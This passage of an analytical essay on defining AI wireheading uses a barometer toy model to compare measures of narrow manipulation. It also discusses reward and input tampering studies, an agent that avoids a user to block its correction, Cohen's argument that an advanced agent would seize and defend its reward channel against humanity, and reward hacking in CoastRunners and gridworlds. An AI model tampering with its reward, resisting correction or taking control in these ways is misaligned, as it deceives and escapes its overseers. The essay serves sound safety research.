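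In the barometer example, suppose each cell is either "high" or "low". If the cells vary independently and both values are equally likely, all detailed states are equally probable. Spreading the probabilities evenly then reconstructs the distribution perfectly, so the information loss is 0 for both M and G. If instead the whole atmosphere is always high or always low, the loss is still 0 for G but almost 1 for M, because the even spread treats the 990 unmeasured cells as independent of the measured ones. The losses for M are backwards, because we can infer the state of the whole atmosphere from ten barometers when all the cells move together, but almost nothing about the other cells when they move independently.

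Counting bits avoids this reversal but isn't much more useful. If the cells are independent, the detailed state contains 1,000 bits. The mean reading keeps about 2.7 of them and the mean pressure about 6.0, so both discard more than 99%. Any average of many variables discards nearly all the information in them, whether it is a narrow measurement or a broad goal.

Both calculations describe the channel before anyone tampers with it. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) defines a version of information loss that applies to interventions. It compares the detailed result of an intervention with a reconstruction, which is made by translating the intervention into the coarse model, predicting its result there, and spreading the prediction evenly back over the detailed states. Zennaro and colleagues acknowledge that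 an even spread may be physically meaningless. The small domes and extra air everywhere both give M = 1,050, so they have the same reconstruction. It spreads its probability over so many arrangements of the unmeasured cells that the actual state gets almost none in either case. The loss is therefore close to 1 for both, and doesn't distinguish a narrow manipulation from a broad one.

### Whether the rest of the world agrees

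If the air pressure has really risen, a new barometer set up anywhere would show the same rise. With the small domes, a new barometer outside them would show nothing unusual.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give this idea an exact form. They consider a latent variable, meaning one that an agent uses to explain its observations but doesn't observe directly. It is a "natural latent" over several parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

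- Mediation: given the latent, the parts are independent of each other.
- Redundancy: each part on its own is enough to determine the latent.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives nearly the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, knowing the detailed state of one chunk barely helps us predict the state of a distant one.

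A natural measure of redundancy is the uncertainty that remains about the latent after someone looks at a single part. Suppose the atmosphere is divided into 100 regions of ten cells, with all the barometers in one region. The AI raises the reading by 50 hPa with probability ½ and otherwise does nothing, so whether it has acted is one bit of information. If it adds air everywhere, each region reveals that bit. If it builds the small domes, only the barometers' region does, and the other 99 each leave the full bit of uncertainty. If it rewrites the readings, no region of air reveals anything.

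In this model, the number of regions that show the change tracks the extent. But redundancy has an advantage when nobody can divide the goal into a list of variables. We can check whether pupils have learned something without a complete list of skills, by looking for the improvement in their coursework, in an exam from another board, or in their performance the following year.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a result about translating concepts between agents. A latent that mediates between the parts determines any latent that is redundant across them, because information that appears in both parts has to pass through whatever explains their connection. A natural latent is therefore a function of any other latent that explains the same connection. If atmospheric pressure is a natural latent over the regions, an AI that makes the same predictions as the designers about those regions, and fully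 explains why the regions agree, must represent the pressure in some form, whatever variables it uses internally.

The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether heads or tails was more common in each. Either batch almost determines the more common side in the other, leaving about 0.058 bits of uncertainty on average. The theorem then guarantees that the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

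Redundancy has two weaknesses as a measure of narrowness. First, if newspapers and weather services copy the falsified readings, thousands of separate parts of the world will show the rise that M reports. To exclude every part that gets its information from M, we would need a causal model of where each part gets its information. Second, redundancy misjudges goals that concern one small place. When an agent honestly puts an apricot on a plate, most of the world shows no sign of it. Extent handles this case better because the goal concerns only the plate.

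### Narrow or merely strange

Perhaps a narrow manipulation is just an improbable one. The small domes, for example, are an odd way to raise air pressure, and an intervention kernel can measure how odd. Rischel and Weichwald give an extreme example, in which someone raises the temperature of a gas by giving a single molecule an absurdly high velocity and leaving the others alone. A kernel would give this intervention a probability of zero or nearly zero, and it is also as narrow as an intervention on a gas can be.

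The barometer model seems to support this at first. Suppose the kernel for setting the mean pressure to 1,000.5 hPa lets each cell vary independently around that value with a standard deviation of 8 hPa. The chance that all ten barometer cells end up at 1,050 hPa or more is then about 1 in 10⁹⁵.

But the CO₂ is improbable too. If engineers have only ever raised the pressure with ordinary air, a kernel based on their behaviour gives CO₂ a probability of about zero, and the same is true of the planetary dome. Improbability therefore measures how strange an action is, and an action of any scale can be strange. A narrow manipulation can also be normal. In a district where teachers routinely correct their pupils' answers before handing in the papers, this cheating would not be improbable under a kernel based on local practice.

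Improbability does explain one of Armstrong's verdicts. He excuses teaching to the test because teachers would largely do it anyway. This reason concerns normal practice, not how much of the syllabus the exam covers. He therefore seems to rely on scale in the CO₂ case and on normality in the school case, and no single measure of size will capture both reasons.

Information loss doesn't vary usefully between cases, but the other four measures compare as follows:

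| Action | Variables determining M and G | Extent | Parts that show the change | Improbable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the counter | 1 and 1,000 | 0% | 0 of 100 | Yes |
| Threaten three officials | 3 and 1,000 | 0% | 0 of 100 | Yes |
| Small domes | 10 and 1,000 | 1% | 1 of 100 | Yes |
| Domes over 500 cells | 10 and 1,000 | 50% | 50 of 100 | Yes |
| Planetary dome | 10 and 1,000 | 100% | 100 of 100 | Yes |
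| CO₂ everywhere | 10 and 1,000 | 100% | 100 of 100 | Yes |
| Pull the lever | 10 and 1,000 | 100% | 100 of 100 | Only if people rarely use it |
| Drill pupils for the exam | 40 and 200 | 20% | Some other tests | No |

Extent and redundancy both match Armstrong's verdicts on the weather. Extent is simpler to compute, and it doesn't require tracing where each piece of evidence came from.

### Cutting the air into smaller cells

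The barometer model has 1,000 cells only because that is a convenient number. Suppose a modeller wants more detail near the instruments and splits each of the ten barometer cells into 1,000 smaller ones. The model now has 10,990 cells, and the small domes change the 10,000 around the barometers. Their extent rises from 1% to 91%, even though the AI's actions and the barometer readings are the same as before.

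Other descriptions reverse the verdict. For example, we can replace the 1,000 pressures with their mean and the first 999 cells' differences from that mean. This loses no information, because the differences of all 1,000 cells add up to zero and the last one follows from the rest. The honest action, adding 50 hPa everywhere, now changes only the mean, which is 0.1% of the variables. The small domes change the mean and all 999 differences, which is 100%. Counting only the variables that make up G doesn't help, because G is now a single variable and both actions change it.

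Spirtes shows that this problem also arises for quantities other than averages. Take two particles at positions 2 and 3 on a line. Let C be twice the first position plus the second, and D the first plus twice the second, so C = 7 and D = 8. You can calculate the positions from C and D, and vice versa. Moving only the first particle, to 0, changes C to 3 and D to 6. Lowering C to 4 while keeping D at 8 moves both particles, to 0 and 4. So an action that is local in one description, changing only one variable, changes both variables in the other. *Green and grue causal variables* (Eberhardt, 2016) extends this result to linear structural equation models in general, in which each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus an error term.

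One argument for treating the positions as the real variables is that each belongs to its own region of space, whereas C and D each mix two regions. Spirtes takes this argument seriously. Changing C reliably without changing D would require coordinating what happens to both particles at the same instant, which would take a signal faster than light. But he doubts that belonging to separate regions is a good general test for variables. GDP and inflation are not properties of separate regions, and neither are a person's IQ and personality, yet researchers study the causes and effects of all of them.

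The reply partly works for the atmosphere. It excludes the description in terms of the mean and the differences, because a cell's difference from the global mean is not a property of that cell alone. It also deals with the CO₂ problem. Suppose the designers want breathable air. If the model has separate variables for the breathable air and the CO₂ in each cell, G depends only on the breathable air, which the AI doesn't change, so the extent is 0%. If the model instead records the total pressure and the CO₂ in each cell, G is the average of total pressure minus CO₂. Both variables change everywhere, so the extent is 100%. Counting regions of space instead of variables gives 100% under either description. But it doesn't prevent anyone from splitting the barometer cells, since the smaller cells are separate regions too.

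Researchers have also studied which variables to use in a causal model. If this work identified one correct set, extent would have one correct value. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* discusses the requirement that an intervention on a cause should have an unambiguous meaning. Total cholesterol fails this requirement. The forum post *But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* applies a similar test by checking each variable against a more detailed model. The post notes that this invites a regress, because we then need a reason to trust the detailed model's variables. It suggests that the regress ends at a level we already trust, such as physics.

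These tests exclude variables that are too coarse but not ones that are too fine. If the air inside each cell is uniform, interventions are well defined on both the 1,000 cells and the 10,990. Eberhardt also considers whether a preference for simpler causal systems could help choose between descriptions. A preference for fewer cells would favour the original model here. But we could keep merging cells until only two were left, one with the barometers and one without, and the small domes would then have an extent of 50%.

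Redundancy faces the same objection, since someone has to decide what counts as one part of the world. Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents already agree on how to divide their observations into parts, and their theorems let the agents differ only in the latent variables used to explain those observations. The division also affects the results. For 1,000 rolls of a die with an unknown bias, they get a poor error bound treating each roll as a separate part, but expect a much better one with two groups of 500.

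### Weighting the cells

An obvious repair is to weight the cells instead of counting them. A cell's weight is the amount by which G rises when the pressure in that cell rises by 1 hPa. In the original model every cell has a weight of 0.001, so the ten barometer cells together have a weight of 1%. If the modeller splits them into 10,000 small cells, each has a weight of 0.000001 and the total is still 1%, so the weighted extent of the small domes is 1% on any grid.

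The repair has an awkward consequence. Suppose the AI raises the pressure by the same amount, p, in every cell that it changes, including all the cells with barometers. M rises by p, and G rises by p times the total weight of the changed cells. So

extent = (rise in G) / (rise in M)

If M and G were equal to begin with, it follows that

M − G = (rise in M) × (1 − extent)

For the small domes, the extent is 0.5/50, or 1%, and the gap is 50 × 0.99, or 49.5 hPa. The extent can be calculated from the gap and the rise in the reading, without looking at any cells. Narrowness then adds nothing to the goal-channel gap, and calling a manipulation narrow only means that the reading exaggerates its success.

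The equation holds for the whole series of growing domes, but extent and the ratio of the two rises differ in other cases. In the following table, extent is the total weight of the cells where anything changes.

| Action | Rise in G | Rise in M | Ratio | Extent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small domes | 0.5 | 50 | 1% | 1% |
| Air everywhere, but barometers that double every change | 50 | 100 | 50% | 100% |
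| CO₂ everywhere, for designers who want breathable air | 0 | 50 | 0% | 100% |
| Small domes, with the air taken from the other 990 cells | 0 | 50 | 0% | 100% |
| Small domes, plus 2 hPa in every other cell | 2.48 | 50 | 5% | 100% |

Extent gives the better answer for the doubling barometers and the CO₂. In both cases the AI has changed the whole atmosphere, and the fault lies in the instruments or in the choice of what to measure. The ratio would treat the CO₂ case the same as the rewritten readings, which Armstrong wanted to avoid.

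The ratio does better in the other two cases. These domes are still small, but a slight change everywhere else raises their extent to 100%. When the AI takes its air from the other cells, each of them loses only about 0.5 hPa. Designers can handle this by ignoring changes below some tolerance t. With t = 1 hPa, the extent of these domes falls back to 1%. The AI that adds 2 hPa everywhere else still exceeds this tolerance, though doing so contributes a little to the goal. If the designers raised t to 10 hPa, it would have to add more than 10 hPa to every cell, which would be a real contribution.

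The weights are straightforward only when G is a sum or an average. If the designers cared about the lowest pressure anywhere on the planet, all the weight would fall on whichever cell was lowest. For a goal such as education, somebody has to decide how much each skill contributes before anyone can compute an extent. A school that regards the 40 tested skills as half of a good education would put the extent of its drilling at 50%, not 20%. Greene (2020), in *Nomadic concepts, variable choice, and the social sciences*, argues that the philosopher James Woodward's criteria for choosing causal variables are hard to apply in the social sciences, where many concepts are contested. Designers who disagree about what education consists of will also disagree about the weights.

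### A large gap with a small extent

The cases in which extent and the ratio disagree are a reason to keep two separate numbers. For an action i in a context u, let

gap = M − G after the action

extent = total weight of the regions in which the action changes anything by more than t

The extent is measured by comparing each region with its state in the same context without the action, so ordinary weather changes don't count. A manipulation is wireheading to the degree that its gap is large and its extent is small.

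The small domes have a gap of 49.5 hPa and an extent of 1%. The rewritten readings, the rewritten counter and the threatened officials all have a gap of 50 hPa (taking the reward as the output of the channel) and an extent of 0%. The lever and the planetary dome have no gap. The CO₂ has a gap of 50 hPa if the designers want breathable air, but its extent is 100%, so it is a serious failure of another kind. These results match Armstrong's verdicts and provide a reason for each.

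The definition also allows for the ambiguous cases that Armstrong expected. Suppose the designers tolerate a gap of 10 hPa and regard an extent of up to 10% as small and anything above 50% as large. Domes over at most 100 cells are then clear wireheading, and domes over more than 500 are not, though the reading remains misleading until they cover 800. Between 100 and 500 cells, it is a matter of degree. The designers have to choose these thresholds, but they can state them in advance, and two people who accept them and the weights will classify any dome the same way.

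The definition gives the wrong answer when the measurement channel runs through the things the goal is about. Suppose G is the average wellbeing of 1,000 people on a scale from 0 to 10, and M is the average of what they report. Both start at 6. The AI threatens everyone until they all report 9, and their real wellbeing falls to 4. The gap is 5, but the extent is 100%, because the threats affect every person whose wellbeing makes up G. Judged by gap and extent, this case resembles the CO₂ one, yet it is surely wireheading, as it was when the AI threatened three officials about the weather.

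One possible fix is to count only the regions, or people, in which the change raises G. The extent of the threats would then correctly be 0%. But the extent of the CO₂ would also be 0%, because it doesn't increase the breathable air anywhere. The fix would therefore misclassify the CO₂, which counting every change classifies correctly.

Teaching to the test also remains hard to classify, because a gap of 24 points and an extent of 20% put the drilling in the ambiguous range. Armstrong would excuse it as normal practice, but neither number depends on what people normally do.

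The gap and extent don't depend on what caused the change, either. They are the same whether a storm left the barometers reading 50 hPa too high or an AI raised their readings by 50 hPa.

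## What it means for the agent to control the channel

A storm and an AI can produce the same barometer readings, so a definition of wireheading also needs a condition about the agent. "The agent controls the channel" can mean that the agent is able to change the reading, that it has an incentive to, or that it actually does. These need separate tests, because an AI may be able to change its readings but have no incentive to, or have a strong incentive but never find out how.

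We can say that an agent is able to control the channel, in a given context, if at least two of its available actions lead to different values of M − G. The AI has this ability in calm weather, when M − G is 0 if it does nothing and 49.5 if it builds the small domes. Being able to change M isn't enough, because an AI that honestly adds air to every cell changes M too. Suppose a storm has left the readings 50 hPa too high, and the AI can only do nothing or add air everywhere. M − G is 50 whichever it chooses, so it can't control the channel.

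### Incentives as paths through a diagram

In a causal influence diagram, squares stand for decisions, diamonds for what the agent maximizes (its utility), and circles for everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides, and every other arrow shows causal influence.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies these diagrams to a system that chooses which posts to show a user and tries to maximize clicks. The system bases its choice on a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect clicks both directly and by changing the user's opinions. An agent has an "instrumental control incentive" on a variable X if influencing X is a means of getting utility. The paper proves that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path from the decision through X to the utility. The changed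 opinions lie on such a path. The original opinions don't, because no arrow leads from the posts to them, so the system can't control them even though it would benefit from doing so.

The designers could instead reward the system for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the original user. The posts would still change the user's opinions, but those changes would no longer affect the utility, so the system would lose its incentive to manipulate the user, even though it still could.

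The exact definition relies on a thought experiment. Let the agent follow an optimal policy. Now change X alone to the value it would have had under some other decision d, and let the consequences reach the utility U. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, some d makes a difference to expected utility:

E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

In the barometer model, arrows lead from the AI's action to all 1,000 cells and to the ten readings, from the first ten cells to the readings, and from the readings to the reward. If air doesn't move between cells, no path leads from the other 990 cells to the reward, so the AI has no incentive to raise the pressure in any of them. A coarser diagram, with arrows from the action to G, from G to M and from M to the reward, would allow an incentive to raise the mean pressure. Designers who drew only the coarse diagram would expect the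 AI to do honest work, even though, according to the detailed diagram, it has no incentive to do that work in 99% of the atmosphere.

Surprisingly, the definition also implies that the AI can have no incentive to control the air even in the ten cells that have barometers. Suppose the AI has three optimal policies, each with a reward of 1,050: add air everywhere, build the small domes or rewrite the readings. If it has built the domes, returning the ten cells to 1,000 hPa lowers the reward to 1,000. If it has rewritten the readings, changing the air doesn't affect the reward. Since rewriting is one of the optimal policies, the AI has no incentive to control any air. It does have an incentive to control the readings, because returning them to 1,000 lowers the reward by 50 under every optimal policy.

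The diagram contains a path through the ten cells, which makes an incentive possible but doesn't guarantee one. Everitt and colleagues' work on reward tampering therefore uses diagrams only to show that an agent lacks an instrumental goal.

An incentive to control M doesn't distinguish wireheading from honest work either. Any action that affects the reward does so through the readings, so even an AI that can only do honest work has this incentive. A diagram can separate the two only if it includes a variable for the relation between G and M.

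### Tampering with the input

Everitt and colleagues include such a variable in their model of input tampering. It represents the relation between the task-relevant features and the input, which is meant to stay within its intended range. In the barometer model, M − G can serve as this variable, with the designers' tolerance as the range. Everitt and colleagues loosely define the relation by how an earlier change in the feature would affect the input. Sealed domes fail that test too, because the readings wouldn't change if the weather later added 10 hPa to every cell outside them.

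A variable of this kind is necessary because the arrows alone don't distinguish the domes from honest work. Rewriting the readings uses a direct arrow from the action to the readings, which honest work doesn't need, but the domes affect the readings through the cells, as honest work does. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (Ward, Everitt and colleagues) describes "path-specific objectives", which make an agent choose as if its actions had no effect along certain paths. Excluding the direct arrow would remove the incentive to rewrite the readings. Stopping the domes this way would mean excluding the path through the cells, which would also leave the AI with no reason to do its job.

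To study input tampering, Everitt and colleagues use a grid in which the agent sees only four nearby tiles and gets reward for the diamonds it last saw in the goal area. When the agent steps on a special tile, it adds a fake diamond to its view, as if it had taped a small picture to its camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by filling all four visible tiles with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

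One of the two proposed remedies is to let the reward function see the agent's whole history of actions and observations. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, then there is a reward function that gives reward only for following that policy. This is more a proof of possibility than a practical method, because designers who could write down the policy could install it directly.

The other remedy computes the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world. In the weather example, an AI that had built the small domes would know that the air elsewhere was unchanged, so its estimate of the mean pressure would be 1,000.5 hPa and its reward would be correct. This works only if the reward function interprets the AI's beliefs correctly and the AI has beliefs about the right things. If the AI learns its model of the world by predicting ten barometers, and air doesn't move between cells,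 it doesn't need to represent the other 990 cells.

### Tampering with the function

To model reward function tampering, Everitt and colleagues distinguish the reward function that the designers intend from the one in force at each moment. In their grid of rocks and diamonds, where the agent can flip two reward settings by standing on them, the function in force is wrong at the start. It rewards rocks and penalizes diamonds until the agent steps on a tile that represents the user, who corrects it. The agent can therefore tamper by flipping the settings or by walking around the user. Its behaviour depends on what its designers built it to maximize:

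| What the agent maximizes | What it does |
|---|---|
| The reward it observes | Sets both settings to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Reward by its current function, allowing for how a new function would change its later choices | Avoids the user and the settings, and collects rocks |
| Reward by its current function, as if that function would guide all its later choices | Walks past the user, who corrects it, and collects diamonds |
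| Reward by the intended function, which it learns about from the user | Visits the user as soon as possible and collects diamonds |
| Reward by the function that would be in force if it had followed a fixed safe policy | Works out that the user would have chosen diamonds, and collects them |

The second and third agents both judge plans by their current, mistaken function. The second foresees that a corrected version of itself would stop collecting rocks, so it stops the user from correcting it. The third lets the user fix the mistake because it plans as if no correction would affect its later choices, and so gains nothing by resisting one.

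These results depend on assumptions, including that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other agents could inspect the reward function, an AI might change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The two learning agents also still have an incentive to get more information, and they might do so by forcibly interrogating the user.

Adding a supervisor doesn't necessarily remove the incentive. Ward and colleagues consider a helper system that advises people on how to rate an AI's behaviour. The people's preferences still lie on a path from the behaviour to the ratings, so the AI still has an incentive to manipulate those preferences, and now also to deceive the helper.

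### Which part of the world is the reward function?

The gridworld's reward formula shows why, as Everitt and colleagues concluded, a standard Markov decision process doesn't determine whether an agent has tampered with its reward function:

reward = (diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area)

Each term is a product, and the designers have to specify which factor belongs to the reward function and which to the world, because the product's form doesn't determine this. An agent can change one factor by delivering a diamond and the other by flipping a setting. The designers also have to add that the agent should not avoid the user. Usage in the field is also unsettled. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that some texts treat the reward function and the reward signal as identical, while others treat the signal as limited and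 perhaps distorted information about the true reward function.

Abstraction can supply part of the missing interpretation. Suppose the designers have stated their goal G and the map that computes G from the detailed state. We could then define the channel as anything that can affect the reward by a route that bypasses the variables making up G. In the gridworld, where G is the number of diamonds minus the number of rocks in the goal area, the channel is the two settings. In the weather example, it includes the readings, the wire, the counter and the officials, but not an air pump, which affects the reward only through the air. Nobody has to name the channel in advance, a requirement that Armstrong criticized in earlier definitions.

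The rule doesn't select the air around the barometers, because that air is part of G. Dealing with the small domes still requires the gap and the extent.

It also misses the agent that walks around the user, because this agent changes no setting. With one rock in the goal area, the uncorrected function gives a reward of 1 where the intended function would give −1, so the gap is 2. This gap already existed, and the agent only preserves it. Its behavior counts as tampering only if someone specifies that meeting the user is the normal course of events. With abstraction, then, the designers no longer decide which object is the reward function, but they do have to decide what the goal is and what counts as ordinary operation. This is an improvement because they have to state the goal anyway.

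### When the goal and the reward have always agreed

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent is likely to act on such an incentive. When people send a reward to show that something in the world is satisfactory, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them, and no observation can refute this.

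In an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a program reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. On the "distal" hypothesis, the reward is the number on the box. On the "proximal" hypothesis, it is the number the camera sees. The argument then needs six premises:

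1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as people do.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it values information.
3. It doesn't start out regarding the distal hypothesis as vastly more plausible than the proximal one.
4. It can test the two hypotheses cheaply.
5. Its available actions include some way of gaining lasting control over its reward.
6. An advanced agent is likely to defeat people who try to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

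Given the first four premises, the agent runs a test, such as holding paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the distal hypothesis. Given the other two premises, it takes control of the camera and defends it indefinitely. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and colleagues add that more energy could always reduce the risk to the camera a little further, so the agent would compete with humanity for all available energy.

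The central step has a simple restatement in terms of the goal-channel gap. Suppose the gap was zero over everything the agent has done so far. "The reward is G" and "the reward is M" then predict exactly the same past rewards, so by Bayes' rule those rewards can't change the hypotheses' relative probability:

P(M | past rewards) / P(G | past rewards) = P(M) / P(G)

Only the agent's prior assumptions favour G or M over the other. But if the agent builds the small domes, G predicts a reward of 1,000.5 and M predicts 1,050. The reward is 1,050, and no experiment could have favoured G instead, because the readings produce the reward.

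Real barometers would make the problem worse. If the mean reading usually differs from the mean pressure by about 2.5 hPa, an agent that could observe both would notice that its reward has always matched the reading exactly but the pressure only approximately. It could then favour M without building anything.

Whether a test is worthwhile depends on the agent's time horizon. Suppose honest work raises the reward by 50 a day, and domes would raise it by 100 a day if the reward is M but by practically nothing if it is G. Suppose also that the agent assigns M a probability of 1%. If it spends a day testing the domes, it has a 1% chance of gaining an extra 50 on every day it cares about, and a 99% chance of losing 50 once. The expected gain exceeds the expected loss if the agent cares about more than 99 days. An agent that cares about only the next five rewards would not run the test, which is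 why Cohen regards short-sighted agents as safer.

The third premise can fail too. For a chess program, "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than "I get reward when a computer on Earth records a win", and Cohen thinks the program would never seriously consider the second. One of the interviewers asked whether designers could create this kind of bias on purpose, by tampering with the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that they would need some signal, such as a button, to tell it this. The proximal hypothesis would then become "the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which again fits all the evidence, so the correction in effect becomes part of the channel. But the new hypothesis is more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to find out whether repeated complications could make an agent ignore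 it.

### Whether trained systems pursue reward

Cohen's argument is about agents that try to get reward. Alex Turner has objected that reward is a signal the training process uses to strengthen whatever produced it, and is not, in general, what a trained system pursues. One of the interviewers put this to Cohen with an analogy. If a breeder picks the dog that does best at a task from each litter, the dogs get better at the task, but none of them learns that anyone is selecting them. Similarly, rewarding an AI for adding air strengthens its tendency to add air, but doesn't necessarily make it aim for a high reading.

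The agent might acquire a goal that is neither G nor M. A commenter on *Defining AI wireheading* noted that a denser atmosphere blocks more cosmic radiation. An AI trained to raise air pressure might therefore learn to protect the Earth from radiation. That goal would have agreed with both G and M throughout training, but the AI might later pursue it by enclosing the planet in an iron shell.

Cohen replies that an agent facing one unfamiliar video game after another has to learn what counts as success in each, perhaps from a score on the screen. Whatever observation it treats as evidence about its goal has the role of a reward, and the agent can tamper with that observation. He also doubts that a system could get far more reward than any person without trying to. He grants that a narrowly trained system may simply "want" to win at chess, but in his terms such a system has an overwhelming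 bias towards the distal hypothesis.

The interviewers also pointed out that evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans mostly don't pursue it. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and is shaped only by lives people have actually lived, so it has not yet adapted them to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can prepare a system for situations that have never occurred.

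The kind of algorithm also matters. Turner's argument was mainly about methods that adjust behaviour directly, without planning from a model of the world. According to a forum question, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disagrees and thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. But even systems that plan may not consult the reward. *Reward Function Design* says that agents in a common class of designs judge complicated plans with a learned value function, which approximates the true reward in familiar situations and departs from it in new ones. Such an agent would evaluate "build domes" with a value function learned while G and M agreed, which could resemble either one.

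Turner is right that an incentive doesn't imply behaviour. A causal influence diagram shows what an optimal agent would gain, not what training will produce. Cohen's reply is strongest for agents that keep learning their goals from feedback while they work, and weaker for systems whose training is over. Experiments with language models provide some evidence about how often trained systems pursue reward.

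A definition of wireheading may not need to settle whether the AI wants a high reading. Suppose an AI builds ten heated greenhouses that happen to enclose the barometers, and the trapped air raises the readings. It has changed M − G, but if it built the greenhouses only to grow food, "manipulates" seems the wrong word. To decide which part of a system counts as its decision, Ward and colleagues ask whether retraining the system under different feedback would change that part. We can adapt this test by asking whether the AI would still have built the greenhouses if its designers had trained it with rewards that didn't depend on the barometers. If not, the greenhouses exist because of their effect on the readings, even if training merely reinforced a habit of building them.

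### Would anyone build a medium-sized dome?

The commenter who doubted that an optimal agent would ever build medium-sized domes argued that the function from an agent's utility to its optimal policy is not continuous. A gradual change in the utility can make the best policy jump from ten small domes to one planetary dome.

The barometer model shows when this happens. Suppose an AI gives weight w to the rise in M and weight 1 − w to the rise in G, and pays a cost for every cell it covers. Domes over m cells, including those with barometers, raise M by 50 hPa and G by 0.05m hPa. If each cell costs 0.01, the AI's utility is

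50w + 0.05m(1 − w) − 0.01m

This is a straight line in m, so the best choice is almost always one of the extremes. The AI covers the whole planet if w is below 0.8 and only the ten barometer cells if w is above 0.8. At exactly 0.8, every dome size is equally good.

The jump disappears if each additional cell costs more than the last, for instance because steel becomes scarce. With a total cost of 0.00002m², the best number of cells is 1,250(1 − w), within the limits of 10 and 1,000. An AI with w = 0.5 covers 625 cells, one with w = 0.8 covers 250, and one with w = 0.9 covers 125. These reasonably simple utility functions produce the domes that the commenter thought no optimal agent would build.

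Where the jump does exist, vagueness matters less in practice, though someone may still have to classify a half-finished dome. If nearly all manipulations have an extent close to 1% or 100%, it makes little difference whether the designers set their threshold at 10% or 50%. This doesn't apply to teaching to the test, because the examiners, not the school, choose how much of the syllabus the exam covers. A jump in the school's best policy therefore won't move the extent of its drilling from 20% towards either end.

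## Why simple and rich environments give different answers

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. Most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets along the route. The agent learned to circle in an isolated lagoon, hitting three targets just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but it scored on average 20% higher than human players. DeepMind (2020) attributes the failure to shaping rewards, which designers add to make a task easier to learn by rewarding steps on the way to its goal. Such rewards can change which behaviour earns the most reward, and in this game they made circling more rewarding than racing.

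In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong argues that the boat is probably not wireheading. Its world isn't particularly rich, and the designers intended it to go round hitting targets, so it has only found an unusual way of doing that. He would be more inclined to call it wireheading if the same thing happened in SimCity, a game about building and running a city, where the score should reflect population, tax revenues, amenities and much else. An agent that got a high score there by going in circles would come much closer to controlling a channel that is narrow compared with the goal.

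Part of this argument, like his verdict on teaching to the test, is about normal behaviour. The rest depends on the word "rich", which could mean that the goal has many parts or that the agent can do many different things. An environment can have one property without the other. Chess allows an enormous number of different games, but its goal has only one part, which is winning. An AI whose only control is a lever that adds air to all 1,000 cells has two actions, but its goal has 1,000 parts.

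### When the goal has few parts

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small version of the boat race on a grid. The boat gets 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. Its true performance, which is hidden from it, is measured over 100 steps as its clockwise movement around the track minus its anticlockwise movement. A boat that keeps moving on and off one arrow tile gets as much reward as one that circles the track clockwise, but its performance is zero.

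The goal-channel gap is clearly large, because the boat gets full reward for no progress, but the extent depends on how G is described. If G is one variable, the net movement at the end, its value is the same as if the boat had stayed still, so the extent is 0%. If G is the sum of 100 separate movements, one for each step, the boat changes all of them and the extent is 100%. Only the second description agrees with Armstrong, and the definition gives no reason to prefer it. With so few parts, extent is not a useful measure of degree.

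The barometer model shows the same effect more gradually. Suppose the atmosphere has only 12 cells, and ten of them still have barometers. Small domes over those ten cells, with 50 hPa of extra air inside, cover 83% of the goal's cells. They raise G by 41.7 hPa and M by 50, so the gap is 8.3 hPa, which is within the designers' tolerance of 10 hPa. The barometers therefore still count as measuring the atmosphere. The next table keeps the ten domes and changes the size of the planet.

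| Cells in the atmosphere | Extent of the ten domes | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 83% | 8.3 hPa |
| 20 | 50% | 25 hPa |
| 100 | 10% | 45 hPa |
| 1,000 | 1% | 49.5 hPa |

Shrinking the planet has the same effect as enlarging the domes. On the smallest planet, no set of domes over all the barometers can be narrow. The AI could put a dome over just one barometer, for an extent of 8%. But it would have to add 500 hPa there to raise the mean reading by 50 hPa, which would raise the true mean by 41.7 hPa, so the gap would again be 8.3 hPa. It could get a gap of 50 hPa by pumping the air for all ten domes out of the two cells without barometers, but that would change every cell.

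Rewriting the readings, by contrast, changes none of the air, so it has a gap of 50 hPa and an extent of 0% on a planet of any size. A simple environment therefore rules out wireheading through the things that make up the goal, but not wireheading that bypasses them.

The domes become narrow when most of the goal is unmeasured, which tends to happen in rich environments because designers can't afford to put instruments everywhere. The number of cells itself doesn't matter. An atmosphere of 1,200 cells with 1,000 barometers gives the same extent and gap as one of 12 cells with ten.

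SimCity differs in that its score could cover every aspect of the city and still leave room for a narrow exploit. If the goal has 20 equally important aspects and the agent's loop improves only one, the extent is 5%. The gap is large only if the loop earns more points than that aspect deserves, as it would if the agent could collect the same points repeatedly.

### The bucket and the tomatoes

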